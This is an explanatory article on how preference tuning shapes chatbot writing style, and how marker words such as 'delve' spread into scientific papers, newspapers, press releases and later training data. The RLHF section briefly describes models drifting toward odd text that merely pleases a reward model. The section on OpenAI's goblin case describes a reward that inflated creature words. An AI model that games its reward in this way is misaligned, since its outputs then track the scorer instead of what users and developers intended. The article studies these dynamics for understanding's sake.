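# How the writing style of preference-tuned language models spreads into human text and later training data

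## How does a chatbot get its writing style?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. People who use them a lot learn to recognise their writing. The models overuse certain words ("delve" became the best-known example in scientific abstracts), keep a warm and even tone, and often break answers up with headings and bullet points. *Tuned style* means the vocabulary, tone and layout that these models use more often than people do, and more often than the same models did earlier in training. Since 2022, researchers have looked for this style in journal articles, news, web pages and speech, and have investigated whether it enters the text used to train later models.

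### From web text to an assistant

The first stage of training is pretraining. A developer gathers a large body of text, mostly from the web (the pretraining corpus), and adjusts the model to predict the next word or fragment of a word. This produces a base model, which can reproduce many facts but continues text where a person would expect an answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models respond to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then runs on through the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009, much like a badly scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made from a Llama 3.1 model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

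Post-training is the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good example answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers by predicting the next word, as it did in pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential version, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI chose with a screening test, wrote the example answers for InstructGPT, and the SFT set held some 13,000 prompts. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method but collected the data slightly differently. A chatbot may therefore get part of its style from the people who wrote its examples. In newer recipes, other models often write the examples. Tülu 3 learned from about a million examples, most of them written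 by models.

### Learning from preferences

Choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Preference tuning uses these choices to make a model more likely to give the answers that raters prefer. The raters can be people or machines. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people.

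Lambert illustrates style with two chatbot answers to someone who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. In the first, the chatbot tells them they will be fine and should practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. In the second, it calls the situation stressful and the reaction normal, then suggests doing one practice run, choosing one or two main points, and resting. The advice is nearly the same, so a rater who prefers the second answer is mostly judging tone, but the training data will record only which answer the rater preferred.

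For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 such pairs, and the comparison set covered 33,000 prompts. From these data the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

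$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The probability that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when A's is higher by 1, and about 88% when A's is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$ over all the pairs.

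Because the reward is one number for a whole answer, accuracy, length, tone and vocabulary all go into the same score. If the winning answers contain a certain word or layout more often than the losing ones, the reward model can improve its predictions by scoring that feature up, whether or not any rater noticed it. (Why raters might lean towards particular words is a separate matter.)

Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They also split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' choices and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by raters they hadn't been trained on, compared with 72.4% for those they had. This small drop suggests that a reward model learns the raters' shared taste more than their personal quirks. But the raters were all hired through the same process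 and worked on data that was over 96% English, and the researchers describe the result as alignment to a specific group of people.

The last step is to tune the model against the reward. The developer has it answer many prompts, scores the answers, and shifts the model towards answers that score well. Left unchecked, this would push the model into odd text that happens to please the reward model, so the objective includes a penalty for distance from the starting point:

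$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model before this step, normally after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model among the kinds of answers that the reward model can score accurately, and it preserves variety in the answers, which might otherwise narrow to a few high-scoring ones.

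How much variety survives depends heavily on $\beta$. The objective has an exact solution, in which the tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In the nervous speaker example, suppose the starting model gives the blunt and the warm answer equally often, and 73% of raters prefer the warm one, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model gives the warm answer 73% of the time, matching the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the warm answer becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the blunt one, so a mild majority preference becomes a nearly fixed habit. Real training only approximates this solution, and real prompts have far more than two possible answers, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate the size of the effect in any actual chatbot.

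Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which achieves the same goal without a separate reward model. It trains the model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one relative to the starting model.

The raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model, made by preference-tuning the base model GPT-3, to GPT-3 itself in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

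### From ChatGPT's release to late 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The user figures below come from OpenAI and were collected in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The description of changes in training mostly follows Lambert's account.

| Year | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Changes in post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Launch in November; a million users in all within five days | SFT, a reward model and RLHF form the standard recipe |
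| 2023 | 100 million in November | Open projects such as Alpaca and Vicuna imitate ChatGPT's behaviour, largely with model-written examples; DPO appears |
| 2024 | 200 million in August, 300 million in December | Tülu 3 adds rewards for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics |
| 2025 | 500 million in March, 800 million in October | Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 put much more weight on checkable problems |
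| 2026 | Over 900 million in February, 1.2 billion by autumn | Several developers train specialist models and combine their skills in one |

Preference tuning is therefore a smaller part of training than in 2022. Lambert still considers it the stage that is mostly about style, while SFT teaches the question-and-answer format and checkable rewards build skill in areas such as mathematics.

OpenAI said at a briefing on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that Google's Gemini app had reached a billion monthly users by August, and that Meta had claimed more than a billion monthly users for its assistant in autumn 2025. These figures can't meaningfully be added together, because some are weekly and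 others monthly, and many people use more than one chatbot. They also measure little beyond exposure, since someone who asks for a recipe reads a few paragraphs of tuned style without publishing anything.

### Style, content and variety

Interpreting the evidence on how far this style has spread requires distinguishing style (how a text says something) from content (what it claims). The two answers about the presentation differ mainly in style, but another of Lambert's examples differs in both. Asked how to sleep better, an early model gives a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a quiet bedroom. A more elaborate answer uses headings, numbered steps and bullet points, but it also adds morning light, a cool room and advice on when to see a clinician.

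Researchers have disagreed about how much later training changes a model. *LIMA* proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use. Lambert thinks this is wrong. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, and its scores on reasoning tests then go up, so in this case the way a model writes is part of its ability. This objection is strongest for reasoning and weaker for a word like "delve", which an author can replace with "look into" without changing any claim. A rise in such words is evidence about style, and researchers need to check separately whether content has shifted as well.

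The other distinction is between word choice and variety of ideas. Essays can all use "delve" while arguing different things, or make the same argument in different words. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review of research, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) treat language, perspective and reasoning as separate kinds of diversity. They also hold that variation in expression reflects deeper cognitive and social differences. If so, a loss of variety in wording might be a sign that those differences are shrinking too, but that connection needs evidence.

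*Output diversity* means how much one model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another, in wording or in meaning. *Homogenisation* means that texts by different people or models become more alike. A word can become fashionable without homogenising texts, because when half of all authors have adopted it, their vocabularies differ more on that point than before it spread.

### The proposed loop

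Sourati and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which models favour common patterns, people who rely on the models take those patterns up, and the patterns pass back into human discourse. A longer version of the idea runs through training data as well. It has four links, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. Tuning creates a style. To show this, researchers have to compare a base model with its tuned version on the same prompts.
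2. People copy the style, by pasting or lightly editing a model's text, or they absorb it and use it unaided. Word counts in published writing cannot tell copying from absorbing. That takes experiments, or speech that nobody scripted.
3. The text reaches the web and other sources of training data. What counts here is the share of model-written text that remains in a corpus once a developer has filtered it.
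4. Later models learn from that text, and pick up the style or lose variety. The cleanest test is to train otherwise identical models with and without it.

The loop can break at any of these points. People may paste chatbot prose into emails that no web crawler reads, or a developer may filter most of it out of the training data. There is also some dispute about where the loop starts. Sourati and colleagues place the origin before tuning, in next-word prediction itself, which they say favours probable continuations and smooths over outliers. They say RLHF then makes this worse. The claim about next-word prediction seems doubtful as it stands. If a base model matched its corpus perfectly and drew words according to its own probabilities, it would produce rare phrasings as often as the corpus does.

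OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a short version of this loop within the company's own training, with no human copying involved. It traces how OpenAI's models came to use goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company later found that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", roughly eighty times the rate in other responses. The main cause was a reward meant to encourage that playful personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers with a creature word than to answers to the same problem without one.

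The habit spread to answers where the reward did not apply. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instruction as in answers with it. Model-written answers also went back into SFT data, and OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5. That model never offered the Nerdy setting, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. This is good evidence that a reward can create a verbal habit that nobody intended, but weaker evidence for the effect of reused text, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, and the company reports no run that left out only the reused answers.

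## How much have words such as "delve" risen in scientific writing?

Much of the evidence that people publish text in the style of preference-tuned models comes from scientific papers. Databases hold millions of dated abstracts going back long before ChatGPT, so researchers can easily count how many contained "delve" in 2015 or 2022 and compare that with later years. Working out how much of a rise comes from language models is harder, because scientific vocabulary changes every year.

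Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted a method from epidemiology to study writing assisted by large language models (LLMs). Epidemiologists can estimate a pandemic's toll by comparing all deaths with the number that earlier years predict, without knowing what killed any particular person. Similarly, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* searched 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words that appeared more often in 2024 than their earlier trend predicted.

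The method needs no sample of model-written text, unlike other approaches, including AI detectors and word lists such as the 21 words that Juzek and Ward found GPT-3.5 overuses in abstracts. The results of those approaches depend on which model researchers choose for their samples and how they prompt it, and nobody knows how well those choices match the models and prompts that scientists use.

### One word, step by step

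A word's frequency, $p$, is the share of a year's abstracts that contain it at least once. An abstract with three uses of "crucial" counts once. The predicted frequency for 2024, $q$, continues the trend from 2021 to 2022 for two more years:

$$q = p_{2022} + 2\,\max(p_{2022}-p_{2021},\,0).$$

Kobak and colleagues left out 2023 because language models could already have affected that year's writing. If a word was becoming rarer, the formula keeps $q$ at the word's 2022 level instead of projecting a further decline, which makes the excess smaller. They measured the excess as both a gap ($p-q$) and a ratio ($p/q$).

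Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the open-access publisher MDPI for 80 suspected marker words, meaning words that tuned models use far more than people did before 2023. For example, "crucial" appeared in 3.3% of abstracts in 2021, 3.5% in 2022 and 9.9% in 2024. The rise from 2021 to 2022 was 0.2 points, so the share expected in 2024 from the earlier trend, $q$, is 3.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.9%. The gap is 9.9 − 3.9 = 6.0 points, or about six extra abstracts in every hundred, and the ratio is about 2.5.

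In PubMed, "delves" was 28 times as frequent in 2024 as predicted, "underscores" nearly 14 times and "showcasing" nearly 11 times. The largest gaps between actual and predicted frequency were for much plainer words: 5.2 percentage points for "potential", 4.1 for "findings" and 3.7 for "crucial".

"Delve" has become much more common in scientific papers, but it was still rare in 2024. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) tracked 12 marker words in six databases. In Scopus, a large index covering all fields, the share of papers with a form of "delve" in the title, abstract or keywords rose by 1,360%, from 0.07% in 2022 to 1.05% in 2024. "Investigate", an ordinary word with a similar meaning, rose by 9%. Among the other comparison words, "highlight" rose by 86% and "enhance" by 96%, probably because models favour these words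 too.

### From words to a share of abstracts

If the prediction is right and models caused the excess, the gap of 5.2 percentage points for "potential" means that at least 5.2% of abstracts in 2024 went through a model. But many model-edited abstracts don't contain "potential", so Kobak and colleagues combined words into groups. For each group, they compared $P$, the share of abstracts containing at least one of its words, with $Q$, the predicted share.

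They built two groups with no words in common. The first has 291 rarer style words, each in fewer than 2% of abstracts. The second has ten common words: "across", "additionally", "comprehensive", "crucial", "enhancing", "exhibited", "insights", "notably", "particularly" and "within". The gap was 13.6 points for the first group and 13.4 for the second. The average, 13.5%, is their lower bound on the share of 2024 abstracts that authors wrote or edited with a model. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so that is at least 200,000 papers.

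A little algebra shows why the true share is probably higher. Let $u$ be the share of abstracts that went through a model, and $m$ the share of those that contain a word from the group. If all abstracts would otherwise have contained such a word at the predicted rate $Q$, then

$$P - Q = u\,(m - Q).$$

The gap equals $u$ only if every model-edited abstract contains a marker word and no other abstract does. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 40% of abstracts would contain one of the ten common words without model editing, and that 80% of model-edited abstracts do. A gap of 13.4 points would then mean that about a third of all abstracts had gone through a model.

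The same formula explains why the count misses model use when authors edit carefully. An author may ask a chatbot to fix the grammar, then delete every "crucial" and "notably" from the result. If enough authors do this, $m$ falls towards $Q$ and the gap shrinks towards zero, no matter how many authors use a model.

Whole papers give marker words more chances to appear. "Crucial" was in 29.8% of MDPI full texts in 2021, 30.0% in 2022 and 59.5% in 2024, so the formula that Kobak and colleagues used gives a prediction of 30.4% and a gap of 29 points. That single word implies a higher bound for MDPI papers than the groups of words did for PubMed abstracts, partly because one edited paragraph is enough for a whole paper to count. (MDPI abstracts also had a higher bound than average in PubMed, at 21%.)

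The bound could also be too high, because it counts authors who picked up "underscore" from their reading and use it without a model's help. Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be much smaller and slower than that of direct use. That seems reasonable for 2024, when the words had been spreading for less than two years, but the assumption becomes riskier each year.

### How the new words differ from those of Covid

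To check whether jumps like this are common, Kobak and colleagues repeated the analysis for every year from 2013. Epidemics caused clear jumps, with "Ebola" about ten times as frequent as predicted in 2015 and "zika" 40 times as frequent in 2017. But no word had a gap of more than one percentage point between 2013 and 2019. During Covid, some words reached ratios above 1,000 and gaps of up to 6 points.

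The researchers counted 190 excess words in 2021, at the height of the Covid effect, and 454 in 2024. They counted forms such as "delve" and "delves" as separate words. Merging such forms reduces the totals to 180 in 2021 and 343 in 2024.

The excess words of the Covid years and of 2024 differed even more in kind than in number. Kobak and colleagues sorted all 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 into content words, which relate to a paper's subject, and style words, without seeing each word's year. The Covid words were nearly all content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", and content words in general were mostly nouns. In 2024, 379 of the excess words were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. A new virus explains why authors started writing "coronavirus", but no new disease or technique would explain the rise of "showcasing".

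Language models had a larger effect on word use than Covid did. Four Covid words ("covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars") together had a gap of 6.9 percentage points in 2021, about half the 13.5-point gap for style words in 2024.

### Which papers have the most marker words

The lower bound varied widely between groups of papers. It was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia, and about 20% for those from China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was also about 20% in computational fields. *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together had a lower bound of 7%, compared with 25% for the MDPI journal *Sensors*. Combining categories gave the highest figures, 34% for South Korean papers in *Sensors* and 41% for computational papers from China.

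These differences do not correspond directly to differences in model use. People writing in a second language have more to gain from a model's help, but native speakers may be quicker to notice and delete an odd "delve". A new habit also appears sooner in journals that publish quickly. Kobak and colleagues suspect that true use across biomedicine was closer to the highest bounds, above 30%, because writers in those groups may have edited the least. Surveys of researchers are consistent with this. However, the argument assumes that use is fairly even across groups, and word counts cannot establish that.

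Comparisons between fields also depend on whether they use relative growth or frequency. Kousha and Thelwall found that the share of mathematics papers containing "delve" rose more than thirtyfold, from 0.02% in 2022 to 0.72% in 2024. The relative rise was far smaller in the arts and humanities, where the word was already more common, but the share there reached 1.67%.

### After 2024, some words fall and others keep rising

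From 2024 onwards, the frequencies of the marker words no longer change in the same direction. The figures below, from Thelwall and Kousha, give the percentage of MDPI full texts that contain each word.

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| intricate | 1.6 | 6.2 | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| crucial | 30.0 | 41.7 | 59.5 | 60.6 |
| underscores | 0.7 | 3.8 | 15.6 | 22.8 |
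| enhance | 29.2 | 37.1 | 52.1 | 65.3 |
| thus | 57.1 | 57.2 | 56.5 | 52.8 |

Thirty of the 80 terms were less common in 2025 than in 2024. "Thus", which was on the list only because a chatbot had suggested that models overuse it, became rarer.

The same split appears in other collections. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. They tested 14,484 common English words, counting "delve" and "delves" as one, for a change of trend after 2022. Of these, 796 surged, 199 declined, and 71 rose and then fell, including "delve", which peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. With so many words tested, some changes will be due to chance or to new topics, so the exact totals matter less than the pattern. The shifts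 were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics.

The longest record comes from CHI, a large annual conference on human-computer interaction. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) covers the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23 over the same years. Of 17 markers that an earlier study had drawn from abstracts in many fields, eleven had more than doubled by 2024, but only six were still at double their old level in 2026. In 2024, "delve" was nearly as frequent in papers that never mentioned language models (0.59) as in papers that did (0.76), so quotations from chatbots don't explain the peak.

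"Delve" has probably become a worse marker of model use. If its fall meant that fewer scientists were using models, "underscore" and "enhance" should have fallen too. A word's excess frequency depends on how many authors use a model and how often the word survives into the published paper, so it can shrink while model use grows. Thelwall and Kousha suggest that authors now avoid the best-known words, that some have moved to models with different habits, and that developers have changed the models, on purpose or by accident. GPT-5, for example, has a weaker preference for "delve" than earlier models.

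Weak evidence suggests that authors' own editing matters. In MDPI abstracts, 45 of the 80 terms became rarer in 2025, compared with 30 in the full texts, and "crucial" fell from 9.9% to 7.9% of abstracts while it held steady in full texts. Authors may edit abstracts more carefully because more people read them. However, many of these words are very rare in abstracts, so their yearly changes are noisy.

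### An estimate for 2025

Marker words go out of date, so an estimate for a later year needs a new list. Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, applied a version of the excess-word method to 149,452 abstracts that the American Society of Civil Engineers published between 2000 and 2025. They chose new words for each year. The common group for 2024 included "employ", "impact" and "utilize", which "offer", "demonstrate" and "insight" had replaced by 2025. Their estimates were 15.3% of abstracts for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025.

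The 26.9% was measured somewhat differently from the 13.5% for PubMed. Sanger and Maurer projected trends to find candidate words, but to measure each group they subtracted its actual share in 2022. Many of the words had been rising for years, so part of the 26.9% may be growth that would have happened anyway. They also picked the words that best separated 2022 from 2025, using only about 5,000 abstracts for 2025, which tends to inflate the difference.

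They also made a stricter estimate, counting an abstract only if it contained at least two common and two rare markers. This gave 11.9% for 2024 and 18.8% for 2025 (95% confidence interval 16.0% to 22.4%). Before 2023, the same rule flagged fewer than 1% of abstracts on average. Both estimates rose by more than half in a year, and this growth is better established than the exact level. Among journals in 2025, the stricter estimate ranged from 12.9% in geotechnical engineering to 34.6% in construction.

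### How far the change goes beyond single words

Bekkerman and colleagues argue that the changes in vocabulary have barely altered scientific language as a whole. They measured lexical diversity, the proportion of different words within a moving window of 50 words, and found no statistically significant change in trend after 2022 in any of the five disciplines. Technical terms kept growing as a share of papers' vocabulary, as they had since 2015. In the preprints they checked, 20 surging marker words together more than doubled in frequency between 2015 and 2025 in both abstracts and main texts, and were about twice as common in abstracts throughout.

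They also found that computer science papers were becoming more alike in their topics, but this trend began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly. Biomedical papers seemed to converge faster after 2022, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed 105 standard phrases about licences, funding, ethics approval and the like.

The "not yet" in Bekkerman and colleagues' title is apt, because these tests are weak. They use one value per year, and only three of the eleven years come after 2022. The estimated trend in lexical diversity shifted upwards after 2022 in all five disciplines, though in mathematics this only slowed a decline. The shifts in mathematics and physics narrowly missed statistical significance. The 1,066 words that changed are about 7% of the common words tested. Bekkerman and colleagues call this vocabulary negligible next to the millions of distinct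 words in the papers they studied, but most of those words must be very rare.

Kosch and colleagues compared CHI papers from 2021–2023 with those from 2024–2026 and found longer words, lower reading-ease scores and a more varied vocabulary within each paper. On most of their measures, the change was larger than any earlier one between consecutive three-year periods since 1982. They date the start of the shift to longer words to 2021 or 2022, before authors could have used ChatGPT, and conclude that models sped up a change already under way. Median word length rose from 5.3 letters in 2020 to 5.4 in 2023 and 5.8 in 2026, which suggests that the acceleration accounts for most of the increase.

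None of this amounts to homogenisation. The most direct test at CHI was the share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper. It averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026, when use of models was presumably highest. The rise also began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it.

The studies so far rely on timing to link the new words to language models. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, more directly compare a model's edits with changes in published papers. They had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers on language technology, using prompts like those their colleagues and students use, such as a request to polish the text. They then compared these edits with changes across 37,760 papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. In the papers, plain words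 such as "use", "good" and "then" became less common relative to "utilize", "comprehensive" and "subsequently", and several of the words that changed most also stood out in the model's edits. Bekkerman and colleagues also found declines in such words, including "good", "happen" and "kind".

Miletić and Falk's result conflicts with the CHI result on variety of vocabulary. Passages that GPT-3.5 had edited used a less varied vocabulary than the originals, while the vocabulary of CHI papers became more varied. The results may both be correct, since Miletić and Falk tested short passages and one early model, whereas the CHI result covers whole papers by authors using whatever tools they liked.

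### What one marker word says about one paper

A word can be good evidence of model use across a million abstracts but poor evidence of it in any one of them. Thelwall and Kousha estimate how often a word is in a paper because of a model, assuming that models caused the word's whole rise since 2021. "Crucial" was in 29.8% of MDPI full texts in 2021 and 60.6% in 2025, so models would account for about half of the 2025 papers that contain it. The share is 78% for "delve", so a reviewer who took that word as proof of model use would be wrong about one time in five. It is 98% for "underscoring", though it would be lower if people had also begun to use the word unaided. At CHI, "delve" was no more frequent in 2026 than in 2022, so it is now almost no evidence that a new CHI paper was written with a model.

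Several marker words in the same paper are stronger evidence of model use than one alone, because models tend to produce them together. Kousha and Thelwall found that 59% of the 2024 biomedical papers containing "delve" also contained "underscore", compared with about 7% in 2022. Some of that increase occurred because "underscore" had become more common overall, but the correlation between the two words also rose, from 0.02 to 0.31.

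Even a test that uses several markers can be wrong. Sanger and Maurer's rule of four markers flagged 94 civil engineering abstracts published in 2022, nearly all of which must have been written before ChatGPT existed. Even a correct guess would show only that a model was used, not whether it translated the author's draft or generated the whole paper.

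## What has changed in other kinds of writing?

Signs of model use also appear in newspapers, press releases, job advertisements and letters of complaint. Some researchers count words, as in the work on scientific abstracts. Others use detectors, programs trained to tell model-written text from human writing. Detectors measure how far people have adopted models, and word counts show how vocabulary is changing. To test whether writers have also begun to make the same points, researchers mostly run experiments in which some people write with a model and others without.

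### Complaints, press releases and job advertisements

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covered the widest range of texts: 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 537,413 company press releases, 304.3 million LinkedIn job adverts and 15,919 United Nations press releases. The texts date from January 2022 to September 2024.

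Liang and colleagues estimate the share of model-written sentences from word counts across a whole collection, without judging individual documents. They had GPT-3.5 produce sample texts to measure how often a model uses each word, then found the share that best fits the counts of many words at once. Kobak and colleagues could give only a lower bound for biomedical abstracts because they didn't know how often model-edited text contains the marker words. Liang and colleagues' estimate depends on how closely GPT-3.5's samples resemble the text that people get from chatbots.

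| Text | Early estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Financial complaints | 1.5% before ChatGPT | 17.7% in August 2024 |
| Press releases on Newswire | 2–3% before ChatGPT | 23.8% in September 2024 |
| Press releases on PRNewswire | 2–3% before ChatGPT | 16.5% in September 2024 |
| Job adverts from small firms | 0–2% before ChatGPT | 5–10% in October 2023 |
| UN press releases | 3.1% in early 2023 | 13.7% in summer 2024 |

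The estimates for the period before ChatGPT should be about zero, so they show how much the method overcounts. In a test on complaints of which 15% were model-written, the method gave an estimate of 17.1%, which suggests that the true figure for August 2024 was closer to 16% than to 17.7%. However, the method also misses model-written text that people have heavily edited, so Liang and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound.

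In most of these collections, model use rose steeply in 2023 and then levelled off. In complaints, it had already reached 15.3% by August 2023. Most people who wanted a chatbot's help may have found it by then, or newer models may have become harder to recognise. Liang and colleagues partly tested the second explanation by repeating the press-release analysis with samples from an August 2024 GPT-4 model. The estimates were only slightly higher, so new model vocabulary probably doesn't explain much of the plateau, though more careful editing still could.

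Among small firms, younger ones used models more in job adverts. The estimated share of text written with models was 14.1% at firms founded after 2015 and 4.0% at those founded before 1980. Across all of LinkedIn it was only 3–4%, because large firms post most of the adverts. In complaints, the share was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates than in other areas (19.9% against 17.4%). This may be because chatbots appeal most to people who find formal letters difficult, but the figures are for neighbourhoods, not for the people who complained.

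### Newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. They ran each through Pangram, a commercial detector that labels texts as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, about 9% in all.

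The 9% figure would mean little if Pangram wrongly flagged a few per cent of human-written articles. Some of the researchers also work for the company that makes Pangram, so its accuracy is worth checking independently. In the paper's best check, Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces (0.1%) from before December 2022, nearly all of which people must have written unaided. In a sample of 1,000 articles, a rival detector, GPTZero, gave the same label to 98.4% of the articles Pangram labelled human, but to only 78.4% of those it labelled AI. False positives therefore probably don't make up most of the 9%, though detectors differ on many of the articles they might flag.

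AI use varied widely among newspapers. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles in papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller ones. Weather reports had the highest rate of any topic, at 27.7%. Two newspaper chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, had rates above 15%, while Hearst's was below 1%. The rate was 31% for articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish. When Russell and colleagues translated 300 English articles with GPT-4.1, Pangram's scores went down on average, which is evidence against machine translation as the explanation for that high rate.

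At the *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal* and *Washington Post*, guest writers seem to have adopted AI before staff did. In summer 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of these papers' opinion pieces, compared with 0.7% of their other articles. The rate for regular columnists was below 0.5%. Most of the flagged opinion pieces were labeled "mixed", which doesn't distinguish between using AI to polish a few sentences and using it to supply the whole argument. Of 200 flagged articles from the wider newspaper collection that the researchers checked by hand, seven disclosed the use of AI.

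Model text can also get into a newspaper without the reporter realising. One *Calexico Chronicle* article that counted as human-written contained an apparently AI-generated quotation about a grant for greener school grounds. Given the estimates for press releases, this probably happens quite often.

Word counts, unlike a detector, can show which words are spreading. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, counted words in a large archive of online news. To find which words a tuned model overuses, Juzek took up to 100,000 sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, gave GPT-4.1-mini the first half of each, and compared its continuation with the journalist's ending. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the journalists' endings. Verbs with this meaning were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, including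 Finnish, Turkish and Chinese.

Juzek then compared how often each language's 20 most overused words appeared in the news of 2020–2021 and of 2023–2024. They became more common in 26 languages, and the average change was a rise of 15.1%. Use of comparison words, which the model and journalists use about equally often, fell by 4.5%. The overused words became 25.5% more common in English and 70.8% more common in German, but a third less common in Persian. The archive consists of shuffled sentences with no record of which newspaper each came from, so changes in the mix of sources could explain some of the rises and falls.

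These rises can't be converted into a share of model-written news. If even one sentence in a hundred had been like the model's continuations, "emphasize" would have become roughly four times as common, yet the English list as a whole rose by only a quarter. It could be that very little of the news in this archive came from a model, that journalists use models in ways that leave fewer of these words in print, or both. Reporters are more likely to ask a model to tidy a paragraph than to continue a half-finished sentence.

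### Do texts written with a model become more alike?

The spread of "emphasize" doesn't show whether articles now resemble one another more. Sourati and colleagues report that variation in style is shrinking on Reddit and in scientific writing. But a study of English news by Fitterer and colleagues, which Juzek cites, found more model-style vocabulary without clear evidence of homogenisation. In published text, topics and writers change along with the tools, so their effects are hard to separate.

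In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) kept the topics and the pool of writers fixed. They hired 38 people to write 300 short essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3, a base model, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, a related preference-tuned model. Writers could reject any suggestion. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

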